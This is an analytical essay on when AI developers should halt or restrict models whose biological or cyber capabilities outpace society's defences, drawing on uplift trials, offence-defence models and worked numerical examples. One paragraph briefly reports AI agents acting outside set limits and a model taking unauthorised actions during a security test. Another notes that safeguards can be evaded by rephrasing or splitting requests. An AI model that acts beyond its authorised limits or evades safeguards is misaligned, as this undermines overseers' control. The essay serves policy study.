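# When a dangerous AI capability should trigger a halt: biological and cyber misuse that defences cannot beat in time

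## The argument and what it assumes

An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. A model that knows virology well helps vaccine researchers, and could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. The threshold argument is that developers must stop or slow down if defences against a model's misuse cannot be ready before attackers have the capability. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A halt is any deliberate stop or delay in training a model, releasing it or giving people access to it.

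The question became practical in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow. Bill Gates went further in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, reported by Constantin in *'The most dangerous thing'* (2026). In his judgement, AI had crossed both the cyber and the biological threshold early in the year, and small groups could now design new pathogens, which only states could do before. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, agreed that AI had crossed a line but pointed out that nothing happened as a result, because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen when it did. The threshold argument is one demanding answer to that complaint.

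### Five premises

Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. The model gives people real uplift towards mass harm.
2. Misusers will get the capability, or an equivalent one, within some period after the first developer has it.
3. Defences will not be in place by the end of that period.
4. The harm that remains, after whatever safeguards and defences do exist, is more than society should tolerate.
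5. A halt would reduce that harm.

So the developer must halt. If any premise fails, the argument no longer supports that conclusion, though there might still be another good reason to halt.

Uplift, in the first premise, means how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. A model that explains how a virus infects cells gives no uplift to someone who could read the same explanation in a textbook. Panjabi notes that someone with a research protocol written by a model would still need the ability to carry it out, as well as synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence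 than a demonstration of uplift. The gap between advice and action is narrower in cybersecurity, because a model's output can itself be working attack code.

The second premise rests on the falling cost of matching an existing model. The most capable model at any moment is very expensive to train, but once one developer has reached a given level of performance, others can reach it for less and less. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. She uses the term "adaptation buffer", or more plainly a head start, for the time between the first developer having a capability and likely misusers having an equivalent one. After Anthropic announced that one of its systems had triggered a new risk level, an article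 in Lawfare made the related point that other developers would soon follow and that nothing obliged them to take the same precautions.

Much of the head start depends on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot recall these models, that users can strip out their protections more easily than those of other models, and that people can run them where nobody is watching. A head start can also end before any such model appears, if thieves copy a model's weights or users find a way round a commercial model's protections.

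Whether the third premise holds depends on whether the head start is long enough to build a defence and put it in place for enough of the people or systems at risk. Toner agrees with many people who worry about misuse that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably prevent them today. But she disagrees that the only remedy is to keep such models from the general public indefinitely. She argues that policing a fixed capability gets harder every year as it gets cheaper, and would become very invasive. She thinks it is better to use the head start to build defences, but she does not promise that it will be long enough, and says that if AI advances very fast she does not much like our chances.

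No test can settle the fourth premise, because it is a judgement about residual risk (the expected harm left after safeguards and defences) and about what would be lost in a halt. Gates, though as alarmed as anyone, complained that Anthropic had set its filters so high that people asking about cancer got a weaker model. How much evidence to require is also disputed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much more significant action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026. But Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence about AI's risks arrives slowly while capabilities improve quickly, so a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

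The fifth premise gets less attention than it deserves. A developer that stops alone may change little if a rival releases an equivalent model a few months later. It may even do harm if the model it withholds is the best tool available for repairing software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he always asked of early proposals to pause AI what anyone would do with the extra time. He was writing mainly about how to control AI systems, but the question also applies to misuse. A three-month delay reduces harm if software companies use it to fix the most dangerous flaws in their products, but mostly postpones the harm if they do nothing.

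Some critics would rather build resilience than restrict AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restrictions on the spread of AI are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a short halt meant to get those defences built. Toner herself favours limited delays of that kind.

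### Who the misusers are

"Misusers" covers people with very different abilities and aims, and the premises can come out differently for each.

Lone actors have the most to gain from a model that supplies expertise. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes Amodei's worry about a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill, and whom AI would raise to the level of a trained virologist. In the extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says he would bet against attacks happening the instant they become possible, but is concerned about the risk added up across millions of people and a few years. For this group, the general release of a model matters a great deal, and so do obstacles to getting materials.

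Criminal groups mostly want money, and an epidemic is poorly suited to extortion, so the threshold argument for ordinary criminals is largely about cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. Terrorist groups differ from ordinary criminals because they can combine a criminal gang's organisation with a wish to kill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, killed 14 people when it released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

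A state already has scientists and hackers, so a public chatbot adds less to its abilities, although specialised tools for designing proteins or genomes could still extend what its experts can do. It may also train its own models or steal someone else's. Withholding a product from the public does little to prevent any of this. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which likewise argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other governments mostly have to deter a state programme. States can also help reduce the risk. The essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* explore whether the United States and China could coordinate against misuse by people who answer to neither government.

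A developer often cannot tell whom it is dealing with. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) recounts five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts. According to Panjabi, one user was a researcher studying how H5N1 influenza adapts to mammals. That person could have been a legitimate scientist, a state employee or neither, and the right response would differ in each case.

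### What a developer can halt

"Stopping AI" can mean stopping any of at least five things, and each choice leaves the capability with different people. People on both sides of this debate talk about stopping AI as if it were one act.

| What stops | Who can still use the capability |
|---|---|
| General release | The developer and the users it selects |
| Access for some users | Everyone else, including any misuser with a good disguise |
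| Use inside the company | Customers, if the model is already on sale; otherwise nobody, though thieves could still copy the weights |
| Training of the next model | Users of existing models; that developer adds nothing new |
| Work across the whole industry | Users of existing models; no participating company goes further |

*'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's ability to launch cyberattacks. Suppose a model of this kind can find hundreds of unknown flaws in widely used software. General release would reveal the flaws to attackers and defenders on the same day. If the companies that maintain the software get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before anyone else looks for them. Ending training of the next model would not fix any of them. The capability therefore justifies holding back general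 release, and it is also a reason to keep the model running for defenders.

The answer changes if the developer learns that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights from its servers. Choosing customers carefully would not prevent that, and the halt that would help is to delay training a more capable model until the servers are secure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which better protection of the weights is one of Anthropic's two main reasons for delaying its next model in November 2026. The answer changes again if the dangerous capability is biological. Early access for vaccine laboratories is worth having, but a vaccine still needs trials and factories, which take longer than a restriction of a few weeks.

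A narrow halt can also turn into a broad one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* recounts that when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying.

An industry-wide stop is the most disputed of the five. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then make a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

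Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, doubts that competitors are bound to race. He imagines two countries, where the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You do better to rush if your rival is rushing, but you may well do better to hold back if it is holding back. The numbers are invented, and they concern losing control of AI rather than misuse. The example still bears on the fifth premise, because restraint that achieves little when one company tries it alone may achieve a lot when its rivals join in.

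### Three kinds of preparation

"Defences" in the third premise can also mean several things. One is safeguards, which a developer applies to its own model to prevent misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter users' requests and the model's responses, check users' identities, and protect the weights from theft. Developers can change safeguards quickly, but Bengio and colleagues found that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

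Barriers outside the model can stop an attacker from carrying out a plan. The standard example is DNA screening, in which a company that makes DNA to order checks whether the sequence is dangerous before shipping it. Panjabi would expand screening at these companies, at laboratories that people can operate remotely, and for benchtop machines that print DNA. Cybersecurity has fewer such barriers because an attacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection.

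The remaining kind of preparation, which includes software patches, vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for restoring services, limits the damage once an attack is under way or likely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats such measures as part of a broader programme of avoiding harm, defending against it and remedying it. The programme takes a capability and its level of spread as given and aims to reduce the expected damage.

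A model's safeguards protect only against misuse of that model. They can lengthen the head start, but they don't prevent misuse of an equivalent open-weight model from another developer. DNA screening and vaccines work whichever model the attacker used. A developer with excellent safeguards may therefore have a good case for releasing its own model today, even if the public is still unprepared for a similar one that is free to download.

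### Why biology and cybersecurity

With the right knowledge, people could use biology or cyberattacks to cause harm on a very large scale, without the rare materials that make nuclear weapons comparatively easy to control. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing of advanced models in four areas: biology, cyber, loss of control and automated AI research. Chemical weapons raise similar concerns, but chemicals do not replicate and spread from person to person as some pathogens do.

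Biology and cybersecurity differ greatly in how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can often write and distribute a patch in days, but nobody can protect a population or refit a country's buildings that quickly. In January 2026, in a passage Axios quotes, Amodei wrote that biology worried him most because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Equally strong capabilities in the two fields could therefore justify a halt in one and not in the other.

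Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, is a separate reason for halting, and it prompted some of the best-known stops of 2026. OpenAI paused training while it investigated agents that had acted outside the limits its researchers set, and Anthropic temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test, as Osmonbekov reports. Loss of control doesn't require a misuser to obtain anything, so there is no head start to measure, and the danger can begin inside the company before release. A developer could therefore have good reason to stop training even with every vaccine and patch in place. Toner says explicitly that her case for adapting to misuse does not extend to loss of control.

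## Theory: when a defence can be ready in time

Whether preparation works depends first on two lengths of time. Call the head start L and the defence time D, and count both from the day the first developer has the capability. A software company that could protect its customers in three months, but hears about the danger two months late, has a D of five months. Defences are ready in time only if

D ≤ L.

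A defence must be ready by the end of the head start, and the residual risk at that point must be tolerable. Engineers can finish a defence on schedule and still leave too many people exposed.

Toner describes two ways to get more time. One is to delay the capability's wide availability, which lengthens L. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, which shortens D because defenders have already done some of the work when the first model arrives. She thought OpenAI's biology tests had already given a clear forecast of models that could help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should start at once.

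### What residual risk depends on

Over some period after misusers get the capability, say a year, residual risk is roughly

attempts × chance of success × share left unprotected × damage.

Attempts are the number of times somebody tries an attack with the model's help. The chance of success is the chance that an attempt works where the defence is missing. The share left unprotected is the fraction of people or systems the defence has not reached, and damage is the harm a successful attack would do if nobody had the defence. Because the four factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. Society can therefore bring the total down to a tolerable level without finishing every defence, if it pushes at least one factor low enough.

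Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by where they interrupt the path from a model to a harm. The measures in their example act on different factors. A criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, hoping to get into an arms manufacturer's computers. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, so fewer emails get sent. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open sensitive files, so fewer of the emails work. It can also keep false documents on its servers, which makes a stolen archive less useful to whoever buys it.

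| Factor | Cyber measure | Biological measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Background checks for staff in some laboratories |
| Chance of success | Detecting intruders before they reach important systems | Screening DNA orders |
| Share left unprotected | Installing patches | Distributing respirators and vaccines |
| Damage | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid | Early detection of outbreaks and rapid treatment |

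### Two invented cases

All the numbers in these two cases are made up. They show how the conditions work and are not estimates.

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in a program that runs on millions of machines, and misusers will have an equally good model in six months. The program's maker needs one month to find and fix the flaws and two more to get the fixes onto 90% of the machines. The rest are old devices that nobody updates. D is three months and L is six, so the defence arrives in time. This assumes that the developer does not release the model to everyone on the first day, which would reduce L to zero.

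In the following year, attackers make 2,000 attempts, each on a machine picked at random. An attempt on an unpatched machine succeeds 30% of the time, and each success costs the owner $1 million. Without any patches, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.3 × 1 × $1 million, or $600 million. With patches on 90% of the machines, it is $60 million. If society would tolerate a loss of $100 million, both conditions hold.

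But real attackers can scan the internet for machines that still run the old version, so they don't pick targets at random. If half their attempts land on unpatched machines, the expected loss rises to $300 million, even though the number of patched machines hasn't changed. The owners would now have to replace the old devices. If that takes a year, D is 12 months rather than three, and the defence is six months late.

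In the biological case, misusers will be able to make a dangerous new virus 18 months from now. They then make five attempts in a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a success would kill 10 million people without protection. The expected toll is a million deaths, with roughly a 90% chance that no attack succeeds and a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Filtered air in buildings and stockpiled respirators would protect 80% of people, but they take five years to put in place. After 18 months they would protect only 20%, so the expected toll would still be 800,000. Waiting the full five years would reduce it to 200,000.

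If governments can get DNA screening working within a year, and it cuts the chance of success from 2% to 0.5%, the expected toll at 18 months is 5 × 0.005 × 0.8 × 10 million, or 200,000 deaths. That is the same toll as after five years of work on buildings, but screening would be ready before the misusers are. Even with both defences, the expected toll is 50,000 deaths, and someone who finds that intolerable would still want a halt.

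The formula is also too simple for epidemics. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, fully protecting 20% of people brings that down to 2.4, and the outbreak still grows. Protecting more than two thirds brings it below one, and the outbreak dies out. A half-finished biological defence may therefore provide much less than half the benefit of a complete one, whereas each patched computer usually means one fewer computer compromised. Nobody can make a vaccine for an invented virus before knowing what the virus is, so much of that work also has to wait until after the attack.

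### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens to the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers succeed compared with how easily defenders stop them, when both sides get better at finding software flaws. In their model a system has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds *d*, both at random and independently, and nobody adds new ones. The defender fixes whatever it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds therefore has a chance of d/N of being useless already, and the attacker can expect to keep

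a × (1 − d/N)

usable flaws, for values of *a* and *d* up to N. Security researchers call these zero-days, because the defender has had no days to fix them.

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, meaning flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds 50, the expected number rises to 25, but it falls back to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the defender has missed most of what the attacker finds, but eventually helps the defender, because few undiscovered flaws remain.

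A head start helps the defender a lot. If the defender finds 90 flaws with the new model while the attacker is still finding 10 with old tools, the attacker can expect only one zero-day. That is better for the defender than if neither side had the model or both got it on the same day. The most dangerous case is a moderately good model that both sides get at the same time, since it puts them in the middle of the curve.

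Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous, partly because automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. In the long run they expect the defender to win if it can find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which leaves out the months an organisation may take to install the fix. The result also assumes that companies will invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, and if *d* is zero, the attacker keeps everything it finds.

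The same pattern appears in other kinds of conflict if four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point of attack defeats an attack there.
- A defender who spends enough can fully protect every point.
- A defender who spends less leaves gaps that an attacker can use.
- The attacker fails overall only by failing everywhere.

Defending a ship against missiles probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way. In that case, doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. Vaccines seem closer to missile defence, since there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each. Respirators and clean air work against many airborne pathogens at once, which makes full protection at least imaginable.

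Other researchers doubt that any one model can settle the balance, even within cybersecurity. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Defenders build the networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose whom to strike and when, and may need only one success. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think offence is often easier to deploy, because using an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole society. Their argument concerns D, because even if an AI model shortens the technical work equally for both sides, defenders still have to get thousands of organisations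 to act.

### What publishing a discovery does

Researchers who make a dangerous discovery face a small version of the developer's decision. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing such a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In that debate, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security.

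Publication helps an attacker who could not have made the discovery alone but can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, a good solution exists, and they can spread it easily. The last two conditions largely determine D.

Software flaws can be fixed quickly because patches are quick to write and many programs update themselves over the internet. Mechanical locks take longer to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the locks of offices and apartment buildings that let anyone with one ordinary key work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. For some viruses there may be no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as the example. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is less likely to improve security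 than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse so often exploits ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

Their analysis covers only security, and they say that the other benefits of openness might outweigh a security cost. The analysis does give developers more choices than releasing everything or nothing. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it already, whereas trained weights help people who could not afford the training. A developer worried about lone attackers might therefore publish the insight and hold back the weights. A developer worried about a rival state might do the opposite, if the rival can pay for the training and lacks only the insight.

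### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The cost of training one image classifier, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a model of a given standard (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

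Together, the two effects mean that a dangerous capability usually appears first at a company that spends heavily, then at smaller companies, and eventually at a price an individual can afford. By then, the first company probably has a stronger model. Pilz and his co-authors suggest using that model for defence, for example to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner thinks using newer models to defend against older ones works to some extent in some cases, while some people conclude that society can always rely on it.

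It can fail in at least three ways. First, performance may reach a ceiling. Once a task is nearly solved, a better model adds little and smaller developers catch up, although a rich company can still run many more copies. Second, the field may strongly favour attack. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Third, the dangerous model may need little computing from the beginning. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3. If a harmful biological tool needed as little, it might first appear outside the large companies, and L could be close to zero before anyone knew there was something to defend against.

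Getting permission to use a defence can take time even when the technology works. An automated cyber defence may need access to sensitive networks and the authority to act without human approval. Governments have to decide whether to allow that, and the months they spend deciding are part of D.

### If no defence is possible

So far we have assumed that D is finite, even if large. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the case where D may be infinite. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

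Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep the method secret, but others would soon have rediscovered it. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but people would have hidden some, and cities would still have been destroyed. Bostrom considers it luck that making a real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

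Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks the world would be in danger while states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

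In his account, a period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the easy method and ends at date D, when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. If such technology is impossible, D is infinite and no head start is long enough. This is a problem for the threshold argument, because a temporary halt makes sense if defenders will eventually catch up, but only postpones the attack if they never can.

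The remaining defence is to prevent attempts, or make them fail, for as long as the method exists. Bostrom thinks a general ability to do this would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time. For biology he also suggests much narrower measures, such as limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. So a virus for which no vaccine is possible does not make D infinite, as long as the virus remains hard to build.

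### What to restrict and what to speed up

It makes sense to develop protective technologies before those that are mostly dangerous, an idea known as differential technology development. This requires changing the order of inventions, which is a much smaller demand than stopping invention. A government following it might pay for better flaw-finding tools for software companies this year and, until DNA screening works, discourage the open release of a model that designs viruses.

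The hard part is deciding which technologies belong on which side. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models that could be misused catastrophically away from terrorists and criminals. As she describes their proposal, governments would track the most advanced chips, companies would guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers. In effect, they would let AI spread freely only where attackers could not use it to do catastrophic harm.

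Toner replies that, as costs fall, a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, applies to more people every year, while a rule about the most advanced models only ever applies to a handful of companies. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil. On this view, restriction can give defenders a few years to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads, but it fails if they don't use that time.

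Developers can also affect the order by what they release. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those first. This is easiest when the defensive tools are useless for attack, but according to the first objection to a halt, they are useful for attack too.

### Defenders may need the dangerous capability

If a developer withholds a flaw-finding model from everyone, including the people who write patches, L gets longer, but so may D.

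A little algebra makes it easier to see when this matters. Suppose a halt lasts h months. It delays misusers by k × h months, where k is 1 if the halt holds them up for its whole length and 0 if it does not delay them at all. It also delays the defence by c × h months, where c is 0 if defenders can carry on as before and 1 if their work stops completely. The defence will be ready in time if

h × (k − c) ≥ D − L.

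If c is as large as k, a halt of any length fails to close the gap. In the second version of the invented cyber case, the defence was six months late. A six-month halt in general release is enough if the program's maker keeps its access to the model and nobody else builds an equivalent one. But if losing access halves the speed of the repairs (c = 0.5) and rivals halve the delay to misusers (k = 0.5), the halt doesn't narrow the gap.

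The best reply is to halt only general release, which keeps c close to zero. This still carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks, because tools for detecting flaws may also help people exploit them. Each additional company with access is also another place from which the model or its findings could leak. Admitting more defenders can therefore shorten both D and L, and developers have to choose how many to admit.

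The objection is weaker in biology, at least for some defences. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how easily people can turn knowledge of an attack into knowledge of a defence, and observe that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a company can make respirators or improve ventilation without a model that designs viruses. Vaccine research is harder to separate from attack research, since a model that can explain how a virus evades immunity would be useful for both. A halt that denied this knowledge to vaccine researchers would have a high c for vaccines and a c close to zero for masks.

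### Rivals may carry on

A second objection is that k may be close to zero if rivals are only a few months behind and carry on. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar argument that researchers often use to defend a risky publication, which is that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. But adopting that norm does not make k any larger for a company whose rivals have adopted a different one.

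The size of k also depends on the misuser. A lone attacker who relies on free models gains nothing directly from a model that a company keeps private, so loses nothing if that company stops. But if the only developer of a comparable open-weight model decides not to release it, that may delay the attacker until another developer releases one. For a state that trains its own models, k is close to zero in both cases.

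Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability. As training gets cheaper, more developers have to agree, and a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing. Even then, they doubt that anyone could fully control the spread. This favours stopping early, because three companies can negotiate with each other more easily than thirty, and the same halt would gain less time if it came later.

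A lone halt may still help if the company uses the time to tell people what it has found. A developer that gives software makers a list of flaws, or warns health agencies about a particular kind of pathogen, shortens D even if k is zero. Most of the benefit then comes from the warning, which the company could have given without halting, and critics of lone halts are right to ask why it didn't just do that.

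### Resilience may do more good

People who raise the last objection accept the danger but dispute the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to adapt by noticing a new risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Restriction mostly affects L, while resilience affects D and the last three factors of residual risk. Resilience also protects against models that nobody managed to restrict. Respirators and disease monitoring are useful in natural pandemics too, so money spent on them is not wasted if the attack never comes.

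Restriction can take a great deal of effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though there was a rare material to control.

But resilience also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour adaptation, note that it took decades to act against smoking after most people understood the harm. They recommend that companies release advanced models in stages so that society has longer to adapt. Toner lists ways her own strategy could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the head start. Or it might prove extremely difficult to change how power and water companies protect their computers.

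In practice the two remedies work better together. In the invented biological case, D was 60 months and L was 18, so the five-year buildings programme would finish 42 months late. If k is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the halt would have to last 105 months, or nearly nine years, and it is hard to imagine any company or government keeping that up. If governments spent enough to finish the programme in 30 months, the gap would shrink to 12 months and the necessary halt to 30. That is still far longer than the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its next model, but a group of governments could at least negotiate over it.

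## Controlled tests of what models add to an attack

A 30-month halt would mean giving up a great deal, and it would be pointless if the model gave attackers no real help. Researchers have four main ways to check whether a model helps attackers, but none covers the whole path from a question typed into a chatbot to a large number of victims.

| Test | What happens | What a high score leaves open |
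|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | A model answers a fixed set of hard questions | Whether anyone could turn the answers into an attack |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, then judge how good it was | How much of that help a less skilled person would have obtained |
| Randomised uplift trial | Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model, and compare the results | How people with more skill, time or determination would do |
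| Simulated network attack | A model tries to break into a practice network by itself | Whether it would succeed against people who are watching and fighting back |

Only a randomised trial measures uplift directly, because it compares people using the model with similar people doing the same task without it. It is also the slowest method. A laboratory trial takes months and needs a room full of equipment, whereas a developer can run a benchmark on every new version of a model.

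Benchmarks are most useful when models do badly on them, because a model that can't answer a student's questions about viruses is unlikely to coach anybody through making one. Benchmarks stopped providing that reassurance in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. After that, there was little serious doubt that models had much of the knowledge, but it was still unclear how much of it an untrained person could use.

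### Novices with a model

AI models can help novices answer biology questions much more accurately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people without expertise who answered questions on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. On a set of virology questions, the novices with models averaged 28% and the others 5%. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%. Across all the tests, accuracy was over 17% with models and about 5% without them, which is about a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer.

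Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether the same advantage appears when people do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

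Each participant then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing the companies behind the models, helped fund the study. It commented on the design but had no authority over it.

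Hong and colleagues decided beforehand that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

This result doesn't rule out that the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval is wide because few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the success rates observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting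 a tripling.

The participants' partial progress suggests that models gave a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, against 55% of those without, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

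In the formula for residual risk, a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success means 40% more expected harm if nothing else changes. But a model that makes an attack look feasible could also increase the number of people who try one, which a trial with paid volunteers can't measure. Attackers also face obstacles that laboratory skill does not remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an idea of how much these obstacles might matter. Its forecasters were asked to imagine that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

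### Why a good plan is not enough

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have trouble putting into words. For example, a biologist can see that cells are unwell, or notice that a colleague's technique will contaminate a sample. Videos show skilled technique, and participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

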